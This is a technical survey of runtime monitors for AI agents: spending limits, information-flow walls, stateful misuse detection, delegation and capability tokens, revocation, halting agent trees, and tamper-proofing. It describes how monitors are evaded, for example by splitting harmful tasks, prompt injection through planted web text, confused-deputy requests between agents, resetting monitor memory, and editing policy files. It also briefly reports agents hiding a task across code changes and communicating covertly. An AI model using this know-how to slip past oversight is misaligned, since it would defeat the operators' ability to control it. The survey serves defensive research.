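Chinaei (2026) warns in *Causality Laundering* that a refusal itself conveys information, which an agent can pass on in a later call that looks harmless. Denning had already described a program that knows a secret number and deliberately commits that many violations, so that its owner can count them in the log. Explaining a refusal helps an honest agent comply, as tests of ActPlane showed, but a detailed explanation can also reveal more about the protected data to an attacker.

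Denning's solution was to check the whole program before it runs, so that no refusal could depend on a secret the program had read. An agent's monitor can do this only when the complete plan exists before the agent reads the data.

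## How can a monitor catch harmless steps that add up to harm?

Labels show a monitor where data came from, but some harm doesn't depend on that. A company may allow its agent to pay a supplier €450, but not forty times in an afternoon. A single step can also be ambiguous. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gives the example of copying images, which may be a backup or part of a covert theft.

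A monitor needs to keep different information depending on how the steps add up to harm. For quantities that accumulate, such as payments, it needs a running total. When two facts are harmful only together, such as the confidential plans of two competing clients, it needs a record of what the agent has already read. When someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, it needs to keep enough of those requests to detect a purpose that isn't clear from any one of them.

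### Totals and sliding windows

Suppose a company considers three limits for an agent that pays invoices. The first caps each payment at €500, the second caps the total since midnight at €2,000, and the third caps the total over any 24 hours at €2,000. The table shows what each limit would do by itself, along with the total each payment would produce.

| Time | Payments requested | Limit per payment | Total since midnight | Total over 24 hours |
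|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 22:00 | Four of €450 | Allow | Allow (€1,800) | Allow (€1,800) |
| Monday 23:00 | One of €450 | Allow | Refuse (€2,250) | Refuse (€2,250) |
| Tuesday 00:30 | Four of €450 | Allow | Allow (€1,800) | Refuse each (€2,250) |
| Tuesday 22:30 | One of €450 | Allow | Refuse (€2,250) | Allow (€450) |

The agent pays €4,500 under the first limit, €3,600 under the second and €2,250 under the third. A limit per payment needs no memory, but anyone can get around it by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. A running total needs one stored number. Because it resets at midnight, though, the agent can spend €3,600 in two and a half hours.

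The sliding window closes that gap. It allows a payment of amount *a* at time *t* only if

*a* + (all payments in the 24 hours before *t*) ≤ €2,000

The monitor therefore has to store the time and amount of each recent payment. Hourly subtotals would also work, if the company accepts that some payments count for up to an hour too long. The total must include payments that the monitor has approved but the bank hasn't yet made; otherwise two agents could spend the same remaining credit, as in Peng's example. A thief could still take €2,000 a day, or €730,000 a year, so a company would probably want a monthly limit as well.

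In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) simulated a purchasing agent with limits of this kind. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, and total spending over 24 hours was supposed to stay below €475,000. One monitor enforced the approval rule but did nothing when spending passed the 24-hour limit. In runs of 1,000 orders, it let no large order through without approval, but the 24-hour total exceeded its limit about 937 times. Slowing the agent down after it crossed the limit reduced that number to about 99.

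The simulated agent earned its reward by spending as much as possible, so these figures are weak evidence about real purchasing. Besanson also notes that any monitor with the same slowdown should do about as well. The 99 remaining cases probably occurred because the monitor was designed to respond after an order instead of before it. A monitor that added each order to the total before the order went through, as in the formula above, could prevent them all, but it would also hold up legitimate orders.

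### Facts from two clients

Financial firms dealt with harmful combinations long before agents existed. An analyst who advises one oil company shouldn't see a competitor's confidential files, although either set of files would be fine alone. In 1989 Brewer and Nash turned this custom into a computer-security policy, the *Chinese Wall*. It groups files by company and puts competing companies into the same conflict class. Within each class, a person may choose any company's files to open first, but can then open only that company's files.

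Another of Brewer and Nash's rules lets people write to a company's files only if they can't read confidential data about any other company. Suppose one analyst works for oil company A and a bank, while a colleague works for oil company B and the same bank. Without the rule, the first analyst could copy A's plans into the bank's file, where the colleague could read them. The rule is severe for an agent that combines information from several clients, since after reading two clients' files it may write to neither.

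The wall also has to apply to the right party. Unlike a person, an agent can start a new session with an empty context and a clean workspace, and so carry over nothing from the last one. An operator could therefore use a separate session for each client. But if both sessions report to the same employee, that employee will have both clients' information, so the wall has to cover the employee too.

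Databases have a related difficulty, the *aggregation problem*, in which a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. A common example is an internal telephone directory, where anyone may look up one number but the full list reveals the organisation's size and structure. Here too, a monitor can keep a running total of how many different entries each person has looked up. Counting doesn't help when the harm comes from linking particular items, such as a list of names and a list of salaries in the same order. Somebody then has to specify in advance which items must not be combined, as with the conflict classes.

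### Policies on the path so far

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general form that covers both totals and walls. A policy is a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent's identity, including registered details such as its purpose. *P* is the path, or the steps the agent has completed in the current task, and *s*\* is the action it proposes. Σ is a record shared across the organisation, such as which agents have opened which clients' files. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. An ordinary permission list is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

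An agent's path can run to thousands of steps, but for most policies the monitor needs to track only a few values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read and whether a person has given approval. It updates these values after each step, and they play the same role as the states of Schneider's automaton. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a monitor can't enforce a barrier between clients using only the agent's own path. This is true if the earlier access happened in another task or through another agent, but the path is enough if one agent opens both clients' files in the same task.

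To combine *n* policies, the monitor calculates

1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If 20 policies each return a score of 5%, the combined score is 64%, so the monitor might block an action even though no single policy gives it a high score. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The formula also treats the policies as independent, although several may depend on the same fact. Kaptein's company, Kyvvu, for now treats the scores in its own product as severity ratings rather than probabilities, because calibrating them would take data on actual violations that it doesn't have.

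The paper's measure of risk for a finished task has a more serious flaw, because it uses only the score of the last step. Its example policy against data leaks gives a positive score only to steps that send data outside. If an agent sends out customer records at step 50 and finishes by saving a local note at step 51, the task ends with a leak score of zero. The highest score along the path would be a better measure. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

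### A ledger of approvals

The system in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* instead uses memory to decide when an agent can act without asking. A program assigns each command to one of 33 classes, such as writing documentation or reading credentials, based only on the command's text. A ledger keeps a counter for each combination of resource and class. A human approval adds one to the counter, and a rejection resets it to zero. Once the counter reaches a threshold, the agent may take that class of action on that resource without asking. Actions in thirteen dangerous classes always require human approval or stay blocked.

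The threshold can follow from the failure rate ε that the operator tolerates and the chance δ of wrongly accepting a worse one:

*N* = ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% requires 59 approvals in a row. The released program uses 10, which can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. The ledger also counts only actions that a person reviewed, so a clean record may reflect how the reviewer judges more than how the agent behaves.

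A path policy can treat an action as more suspicious because of earlier steps, whereas earlier approvals in the ledger only make the next action less suspicious. Once ordinary shell commands have passed the threshold, the next one runs regardless of what the agent did just before. The classifier also misses harm that comes from a combination of commands. It recognises a single command that downloads and runs a script, but it recognised none of three test cases that split these steps across separate commands. The paper acknowledges that better patterns wouldn't solve this, because the danger comes from how the commands relate to each other.

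Classifying each command on its own lets an auditor check the classification without reconstructing the run. The ledger is a sensible way to reduce approval fatigue, but anything that accumulates across commands needs a separate limit.

### Monitors that read the sequence of requests

Fixed rules are of little use against a harmful task split into small requests, because the purpose may be new and no request states it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets by giving it small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

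*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor configurations on single conversations. The data include 583 harmless tasks, prompt injections from AgentDojo, and 582 harmful tasks that are each split into three to thirteen requests. In most configurations, a judge model scores each step from 1 to 10, and the monitor raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold. The threshold is set so that the monitor flags no more than 10% of harmless conversations.

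Pramod and colleagues also measured timing. In each harmful conversation, they marked a "harm window" that runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that completes the harm. The table gives results with Gemma 4 26B as the judge.

| What the judge reads and rates | Split-up tasks flagged | First flag inside the harm window | Injections flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
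|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The whole conversation; rates the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% | Exceeds the false-alarm limit | – |
| The whole conversation; rates the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotes from the conversation, which a first model call selects | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Reading the history clearly helps with split-up tasks, but what the judge rates matters just as much. In the injection tests, the harmful and harmless conversations contain the same planted text, but the agent ignores it in the harmless ones. Only the agent's actions distinguish the two, so a judge that rates the content of the conversation can't separate them. More history isn't always enough either. Pramod and colleagues cite another study in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes, and only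 a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

Nearly all the badly timed flags on split-up tasks came too early. They often fell on preparatory steps, though in one of the 21 cases Pramod and colleagues inspected, nothing harmful had appeared. An operator who mainly wants to stop misuse may not mind an early flag, but it is less useful when the agent would have refused anyway. With most judge models, the monitors that rate actions flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step.

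These monitors also require a lot of computation. A judge that rereads the history at every message of a 200-message conversation processes about 100 times as much text as the conversation contains, unless the system caches earlier work. The benchmark is synthetic, since one Gemma model wrote all the agent's replies and simulated all the tools. The timing results are also somewhat too favorable, because choosing the threshold on separate data lowered the share of well-timed flags on split-up tasks by about 12 percentage points.

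### Linking sessions and accounts

A monitor that stores only the current conversation loses its record when the user opens another. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a record for each user instead. Experts first list the components that each harmful project needs. After each session, a model marks which of them the agent's output supplied, and the monitor adds these to the user's record. The monitor flags the user once the record contains a set share of the components for any listed project.

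In 336 test scenarios, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while using the accumulated record caught 75.0%. A judge that read the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions caught 72.0%. The record, which counts each component only once, was more robust to repetition. In a separate test, when the history contained 25 copies of one session, the judge's detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, while the record's fell from 73% to 66%. But the tests covered only two kinds of harmful project, and the method can't detect a project that no expert has described.

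Brown and colleagues' monitor groups related requests from different accounts. It scores each request, then turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It uses these vectors to form the groups. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a judge model reads its most suspicious requests together.

With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 81–87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with a similar false-alarm rate caught 75%. At 100 to one, this monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one caught 55%, both with false alarms in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The advantage is useful but modest, and attacks are probably much rarer than one in 100 in real traffic. The monitor adds negligible delay to about 99% of requests because the judge rarely has to read a group.

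Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume the monitor has no reliable information about who sent a request. They trained a small model to give similar vectors to requests that serve the same harmful goal, even when they share little wording. The system refuses a new request if its vector is close enough to the vector of any earlier request, regardless of who sent it. A second model recognises near-duplicates of earlier requests and repeats the earlier decision, which keeps common harmless questions from triggering refusals.

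TwinGate refused at least one request in over 76% of harmful tasks, and it refused fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. It handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors. But it can refuse a user's request because of something a stranger asked, and the operator then can't point to anything the user did to explain the refusal.

### Errors per step and per run

TwinGate's 0.2% looks fifty times better than the 10% that Pramod and colleagues allow, but the first is a share of requests and the second a share of conversations. If errors are independent and each step has a false-alarm rate *p*, the chance that a harmless run of *n* steps triggers at least one false alarm is

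1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per request would flag 9.5% of harmless 50-request conversations. At 0.5% per step, it would flag 63% of harmless 200-step runs. To flag only 1% of those runs, it could raise only one false alarm in about 20,000 steps.

A monitor's errors are rarely independent. If it keeps misjudging the same harmless command, its false alarms will be concentrated in the runs that use that command. With 200-step runs, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per step could flag anywhere from 0.5% to 100% of runs, depending on how its false alarms are distributed. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms on whole runs.

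Longer runs also give the monitor more chances to detect an attack, but only if individual steps look suspicious. A monitor that flags each harmful step 30% of the time has a 92% chance of catching at least one of seven. If the seven steps look no different from harmless ones, a monitor with a 0.5% false-alarm rate has only a 3.4% chance of flagging any of them.

The same arithmetic applies to actions exempted from review based on a ledger. An operator who accepts a 0.5% failure rate should expect five failures in 1,000 unattended actions, and *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* reports a 99.3% chance of at least one.

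One remedy is to set the threshold on whole runs from the start. The operator records the highest suspicion score in each of many harmless runs, then picks a threshold that only 1% of these scores exceed. The runs should be as long as those the monitor will face, since longer runs have more chances to produce a high score. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found that, on mathematical reasoning and red-teaming data, a simple threshold calibrated to control the risk of error was competitive with monitors based on sequential hypothesis testing.

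### When to forget, and who can connect the traces

A monitor's memory is of little use if the person being monitored can erase it. Anyone can reset a conversation monitor by opening a new conversation. A sliding window is harder to manipulate because payments drop out only as time passes. A Chinese Wall should last until the information is no longer confidential, for example once the client has published its plans. A rejection also erases progress in the approval ledger, but this reset is safe because it leads to more scrutiny.

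Isak and Dressman's record never resets, so waiting doesn't help an attacker. But a security researcher who asks legitimate questions for years might eventually collect every component on a list. Adding harmless sessions had little effect on accuracy in their tests, but they don't report testing professionals who work in the same field as the harmful project. Some expiry date seems necessary, even though patient attackers could wait for it to pass.

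Storage can limit how much history a monitor keeps. One of TwinGate's processors can hold about six million past requests, or about an hour's worth at 1,700 requests a second. Sun and colleagues also say that keeping users' requests indefinitely violates privacy principles. When space runs out, TwinGate merges similar old requests. Detection held up well when the memory could hold 25% of all requests, even with the parts of each attack spread as far apart as possible, but it declined noticeably at 15%.

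Which steps a monitor can connect depends on who runs it. A tool server receives only the calls made to it, and a harness usually has the record of only one run. A company can combine the records of all its agents, and a model provider can compare accounts from many customers. Isak and Dressman suggest that providers could also link accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses. This would make it harder to spread an attack over several accounts, but it would also connect accounts that people keep separate for good reasons, and may link unrelated people who share an office's internet address.

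The records are themselves sensitive. Brown and colleagues' judge reads text from several customers' accounts at once. Isak and Dressman's record needs to list only components, but a false entry could cast suspicion on someone for years. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a full audit trail contains the data it should protect. They suggest keeping the monitor's decisions available to auditors but allowing access to the contents of each step only when investigating incidents.

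Much of this surveillance is unnecessary for payments, because the company can attach the limit to the bank account, where every payment counts towards the total, whichever session, agent or sub-agent requested it. A split-up request for harmful information has no equivalent of the bank account, because only the attacker combines the pieces. If the attacker uses several model providers, none of them has the whole sequence.

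## What happens to a policy when an agent delegates?

Every payment from a bank account counts toward its spending limit, whichever agent requested it. Most other policies depend on who is asking, which becomes unclear once one agent works for another. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of this problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users of its compiler could name a file for debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to the files there, including the company's billing records. A user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

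The operating system did check that write, but only for whether the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, which it was. The compiler had rights from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and the check didn't establish whose rights the write relied on.

### A search agent and a smart lock

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this pattern with agents. In its example, the agents on a system broadcast messages to one another, and one of them controls the front-door lock. A user installs a web-search agent from an outside source. The search agent has no access to the unlocking tool, but its developer has given it hidden instructions to ask for the door to be unlocked before every search. The lock agent receives the request and opens the door.

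Each check passes on its own, because the search agent is allowed to send messages and the lock agent is allowed to unlock the door. The attack doesn't require a malicious developer, since a benign search agent might pass on the same request after reading text planted on a web page.

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a monitor that checks the whole path behind a tool call. An operator labels agents, tools and databases in advance, for example marking the search agent as unverified and the unlocking tool as highly sensitive. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of their messages and tool calls. One rule blocks any call to a tool above low sensitivity if a path leads to it from an unverified agent, no matter how many trusted agents are in between. In the example, SEAgent refuses the call because the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool.

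SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1% without a defence to zero, and no attacks succeeded against it on InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark. In a separate test of harmless tasks, SEAgent raised false alarms only on tasks with three or more tools, at a rate of 5.1%.

These tests used single agents, and the only evidence on confused deputies is the door-lock case. Ji and colleagues also ran teams of five and nine agents, but a language model simulated the tools, so the policies weren't enforced. The results therefore don't show how much legitimate teamwork the rule would block. It could block a lot, since an unverified travel agent could never book anything through a trusted payment agent, even at the user's request. An operator can have SEAgent ask the user in such cases instead of refusing.

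### What a sub-agent may inherit

Another approach is to reduce an agent's rights whenever it acts for someone else. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes each agent's scope by the resources *R* it may use, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle, and the combinations of actions *X* it must not perform. When a parent with scope 1 delegates to an agent whose role has scope 2, the sub-agent receives

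(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

One option is to give the delegated agent only the rights that both its own scope and the delegator's contain, and to hold it to the prohibitions of both. A lock agent could then unlock the door for the user but not for a search agent, which has no right to unlock it. However, a coordinating agent would need every right its sub-agents will use, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

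Delegated rights also need limits on time and money. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires a delegation to expire no later than the parent agent's authority and to have a budget no larger than what the parent has left. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds a limit on how many times agents may pass authority on.

Muruaga proves that the resources within an agent's reach never increase along a chain of delegation. The proof requires each sub-agent to inherit the amount its parent has already used, since otherwise an agent near its limit could get around it by delegating. The result covers a single chain, so it doesn't by itself limit what several sub-agents of the same parent can do together. To enforce the forbidden combinations, the monitor must also handle requests one at a time. If it checked two requests at once, one sub-agent could get permission to read a confidential file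 while another got permission to send a message outside.

In Muruaga's tests on InjecAgent, forbidding certain combinations of actions blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. Even the complete list let through 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful action, because the system checks an action's type but not its arguments. On AgentDojo, the share of users' tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions.

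A parent agent passes rights down to its sub-agents, but data move both ways, so messages in both directions must carry security labels. A parent that has read the confidential inventory may include server names in its instructions to a sub-agent. Those instructions need the "confidential" label, or the sub-agent could send the names to an outside site. In the other direction, a sub-agent that has read a hostile web page may return text containing a planted instruction. If that reply lacks an "untrusted" label, the parent may treat the attacker's text as trusted advice from the sub-agent.

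In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn that a summary can mix an approval with factual remarks and so obscure what someone approved. They suggest linking each claim in a summary to its original evidence and recording which decisions that evidence may influence. The multi-agent version of CaMeL is stricter. It sends trusted instructions through one channel and tool data through another, so the data never enter the receiving planner's instructions.

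### Five hundred dollars among three sub-agents

Suppose a user gives an agent $500 to buy three parts, and the agent has a different sub-agent buy each one. The parts cost $300, $120 and $60, or $480 in total.

| How the limit reaches the sub-agents | Most they can spend together | What happens to the three purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Each receives a copy of the $500 limit | $1,500 | All go through |
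| The parent divides the $500 equally | $500 | The monitor refuses the $300 part |
| All three draw on one shared counter | $500 | All go through |

With copied limits, the sub-agents can spend three times what the user allowed without any of them exceeding its own limit. Equal shares prevent this, but they block a purchase the user could afford. The shared counter does better on both counts, as long as it includes purchases that are still under way. It allows a new purchase of amount *a* only if

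spent + reserved + *a* ≤ $500

As Zhou and Zhang point out, checking this condition and reserving the amount must be one indivisible step to avoid the overspending in Peng's example.

The drawback of a shared counter is that every purchase has to go through it, so all spending stops if it fails. Sub-agents from different firms would also have to agree on who runs it. A compromise is to let each sub-agent draw, say, $50 at a time from the shared remainder and spend it without checking the counter for each purchase. The total still can't exceed $500, but some of the money may sit unused with one sub-agent while another needs it.

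### A payment with an unknown outcome

A shared counter is less reliable when the seller doesn't answer. Suppose the request for the $300 part times out. If the parent releases the reservation and gives the job to another sub-agent, the user may pay twice. Payment services can recognise a repeated request by an identifier that stays the same across attempts. But Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the order, splitting it or using a different tool, so the new attempt may not carry the old identifier.

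Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, address this by keeping one reservation for an approved action through all attempts to carry it out. The user approves a list of permitted actions, and each one then goes through four steps:

1. The monitor ties the proposed action to the user's approval and the current session.
2. It reserves one use of the approval and issues a single-use permit.
3. The component that holds the service's credentials claims the permit.
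4. At the commit point, that component checks that the request is exactly the approved one and that the relevant state at the service hasn't changed.

The monitor checks at each of the first three steps that the approval still stands. If the service's answer gets lost, the money stays reserved until someone finds out what happened. AID-Guard releases the reservation, or transfers it to one replacement request, only when there is proof that the original request had no effect and that the service will reject it if it arrives late.

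Tong and colleagues tried this recovery with Stripe's test mode for payments and with Resend, an email service. In 40 trials, they cancelled a request at the service, then sent a replacement, and no duplicate occurred. In another experiment, they assumed an attacker fully controlled the agent and submitted 44 attacks directly. All 44 succeeded without protection, but AID-Guard blocked them all and allowed 44 matching legitimate requests.

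The strict version also blocked a lot of useful work. Out of 48 harmless AgentDojo runs, the number that succeeded fell from 41 to 20 with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent and from 42 to 25 with Qwen3 Max. The policy allowed only the exact calls in the benchmark's own solution, each once, so the monitor usually refused an agent that had chosen a permitted tool but different arguments. In a later set of runs, a looser policy with typed arguments and up to three uses raised successes from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen, and still no attack succeeded.

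The prototype also slows the agent down, raising the median time per action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds. AID-Guard's design treats sub-agents as untrusted, but AgentDojo gives each task to a single agent, so these results don't show how well the system works with a tree of agents.

### Tokens that can only be narrowed

Hardy's story is subtitled "or why capabilities might have been invented". A *capability* is a reference to an object that also conveys the right to use it. In a system with capabilities, the user would have given the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would have used it to write the output. The user would have had no capability for the billing file, and so couldn't have passed one on.

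A *macaroon* is a token that gives similar protection across a network. A service with a secret key *K* issues a token, and anyone who holds the token can add restrictions, called caveats, before passing it on. Each caveat produces a new signature from the previous one:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, caveat *i*)

HMAC combines a key with a text in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. Suppose an agent adds the caveat "only from supplier 12" and gives its sub-agent the token with the newest signature. The sub-agent can add "only until 18:00", but it can't remove the supplier caveat, because it doesn't have the earlier signature. The service recalculates the whole chain from *K* and checks every caveat. An agent can therefore narrow a token without contacting the service.

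A macaroon prevents a sub-agent from gaining more rights than the agent that delegated to it, but it doesn't limit the total use of a right. If an agent copies a macaroon with the caveat "at most $500" to three sub-agents, together they can spend up to $1,500 unless the service keeps a shared count of their spending.

*Token exchange* mainly records on whose behalf an agent acts. It is part of OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program access a user's account without the user's password. An agent trades one token for another that names both the user and the agent. Nested entries can list further agents in the chain, and another entry can restrict who may act for whom. Muruaga points out that this record doesn't narrow the rights at each step, so the server that issues the token has to do that separately.

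Current agent standards build on this foundation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, bases its authorization on OAuth 2.1. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. According to Zhou and Zhang, these standards cover broad permissions and the identity of each endpoint, whereas research proposals such as AIP bind a credential to a particular call.

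A careful policy can fail if the permissions issued under it are too broad. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. But it then issues a credential that lets the agent send mail with no further limits. The mail service would accept this credential and deliver the summary even if the agent addressed it to Bob.

### Process, agent, task or user

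These mechanisms do not determine which party a policy should bind. Errico's specification for agent monitors keeps the human user, the service account and the agent's session as separate parts of an action's identity. The choice of party matters more when a system creates hundreds of agents or when the agents belong to different firms.

| The policy binds | With hundreds of agents | Across firms |
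|---|---|---|
| The process | Child processes can inherit restrictions, but agents that share a process look the same to the kernel. | The kernel can't follow work onto another firm's machine. |
| The agent's identity | Each new agent may start with a clean record and a fresh allowance. | Each firm has to trust the identities that the others issue. |
| The task | All agents share one history and budget, and the shared record may become a bottleneck. | The firms have to share that record or divide the budget in advance. |
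| The original user | Limits hold across tasks, but one faulty agent can use up everything the user has. | An outside firm may be unable to verify the user, or may have no right to know who it is. |

A $500 limit per agent identity would let 100 new agents spend $50,000 in total. Binding the limit to the task prevents this, but an agent may be able to start a second task. Muruaga's own tests include such a case, in which an attacker gets through by splitting the forbidden combination between two sessions, because the system keeps a separate history for each session.

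Binding everything to the original user closes that gap for budgets but is dangerous for rights. If every sub-agent may do whatever the user may do, a hijacked search agent can unlock the door itself. It is safer to charge spending to the user or the task and narrow each agent's rights separately.

### Withdrawing one delegation

A user or agent must also be able to take back authority it has delegated. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation works if each agent has only one parent, but several agents often share a specialist. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an agent C that works for both A and B and has delegated part of its work to D. If A withdraws its delegation, C and D should keep working for B, but a monitor that cuts off everything below A's link to C would stop them both.

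The opposite error occurs when D works only through A's delegation but belongs to another firm. A system that looks only at its own firm's records would cut off C and miss D. Liu and colleagues define the correct set for a withdrawn delegation *e* in a graph *G* as

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

When delegations are withdrawn, the system should deactivate every agent that had a path of valid delegations from a trusted starting point and no longer has one. If A and B, the only agents delegating to C, withdraw their delegations at the same time, the system has to remove both before it recalculates which agents still have a path. A system that handles each withdrawal separately and combines the results would wrongly leave C active, because each time it would still find a path through the other agent.

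Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph. Thirteen contained an agent with more than one parent, and eight shared an agent across organisations. The method kept all 320 shared agents that had another valid parent running, whereas cutting off the whole subtree would have stopped them. The method applies only when one valid parent is enough, so a policy that requires two approvals needs a different formula. It also doesn't cover how the other organisations learn of a withdrawal.

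Letting C continue is also risky, because C may still have unfinished work from A. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore records which source of authority each piece of work depends on. C may keep working for B, but it can finish A's job only if B's authority independently covers that job and the system explicitly transfers it.

### Stopping the whole tree

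Sometimes an operator needs to stop every agent in a task at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A central halt is much better than passing the order from parent to child, because agents at the bottom could create more agents before the order reached them. If each level took 35 seconds, a four-level tree would take 140 seconds to stop.

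If 200 agents each make a tool call every ten seconds, they can make 700 calls in the 35 seconds before the halt takes effect. Stopping model output also prevents only new requests from those models. Running scripts, scheduled jobs, queued messages and sub-agents that run on another company's models can all continue.

The frameworks that run agents have a similar weakness. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six of them, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In each one, at least one kind of tool call could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Five of the frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, a parallel step could take effect during the pause, even if the person then rejected the plan. When live models drove the frameworks in tasks designed to allow this, it happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It didn't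 happen in ordinary customer-service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time.

Khan's remedy is to route every effect through a gate outside the framework. In the tests, the gate blocked all the violations and added about one millisecond per write. Such a gate can enforce a halt immediately, even while the models are still producing output, but only for effects that pass through it.

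Zhu and Wang extend the idea to several services. Their system records that the task's authority has ended and stops issuing new rights under it. Each service then installs a barrier against requests that depend on the old authority and reports which of them it had already accepted. The system also accounts for messages in transit, since one service may report an empty queue just before a message from another arrives. In a small set of scripted tests without real services, the barrier stopped late actions that went through when the system only cancelled the task or only ended its authority.

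An operator also can't rely on the recorded tree to show every connection between agents. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that agents assumed to be isolated had been communicating with each other.

Zhu and Wang's system reports one of three results: the old authority can no longer cause anything new, something is still active, or the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success. If an outside firm can't confirm whether it has stopped a $300 order, the operator should keep that $300 reserved when giving the rest of the budget to a new group of agents.

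## Can the monitor be kept out of the agent's reach and small enough to verify?

Like every other monitor, a barrier that stops a halted task works only as long as the agent can't alter it. This leaves two of Anderson's requirements, that the monitor be tamper-proof and that it be small enough to analyse. The first requirement is hard to meet when the agent has a shell, which often runs under the same account as the monitor.

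### What the agent must not be able to change

A monitor's verdicts depend on more than its program code:

- **The policy text.** Coding projects usually keep their instruction files next to the code, where the agent has to write, and *ActPlane* notes that agents increasingly maintain those files themselves. The copy that the monitor enforces has to be somewhere else.
- **The monitor's process.** If the monitor stops, the agent's actions must fail instead of going through unchecked.
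- **The stored history.** Anyone who resets a spending total or removes a security label changes the next verdict without touching a rule.
- **The credentials.** An agent that holds the mail service's key can send mail without passing the monitor, so the key belongs with the monitor or behind it.
- **The configuration that the harness loads.** Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness with built-in permission checks. They warn that a plugin, a tool server, a sub-agent or a skill (a package of instructions and tools) can let the agent do more than the user expected.

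The protection of all five depends mainly on where the monitor runs.

| Where the monitor runs | What code run by the agent could alter | What the protection relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness process | Everything, if the code runs in that process; otherwise any files of the harness that its account can write | The agent's code staying out of the process and its files |
| In a separate process | Nothing in the monitor, if it has its own account and owns its files | The kernel keeping accounts apart |
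| In the kernel | Nothing without administrator rights; potentially everything with them | A sound kernel and an agent without those rights |
| Outside the agent's virtual machine | Nothing in the monitor, even with administrator rights inside the machine | The virtualization software and the host |

*AgentKernel* criticises policy libraries that run inside the agent's process, such as the policy engine in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, because any code in that process could change the policy or skip the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026) extends the objection to Progent and CaMeL, arguing that an attacker can use the model to influence the environment they run in. It proposes a gateway on another machine that uses cryptography to verify who sent each message.

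This objection applies only to agents that can run code. A model that has only email and calendar tools produces text, which the harness treats as a request. An attacker who controls that text controls the agent's requests but not the code that checks them. Progent's results on AgentDojo therefore don't depend on a separate machine. If the agent had a shell or a Python interpreter, they would depend on some form of isolation.

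Running the monitor as a separate process helps little if it shares the agent's account, because programs under one account can usually change the same files. A kernel monitor such as ActPlane is harder for the agent to reach. But agents that install software often have administrator rights, and the operator then has to restrict those rights or move the monitor further from the agent.

*ClawLess* (2026) describes a monitor built around a user-space kernel, a program that handles system calls in place of the real kernel. Scripts that the agent runs get a sandbox with only some of the agent's permissions. The operator can replace the rules without interrupting the system, but any program that can replace them becomes part of the trusted base.

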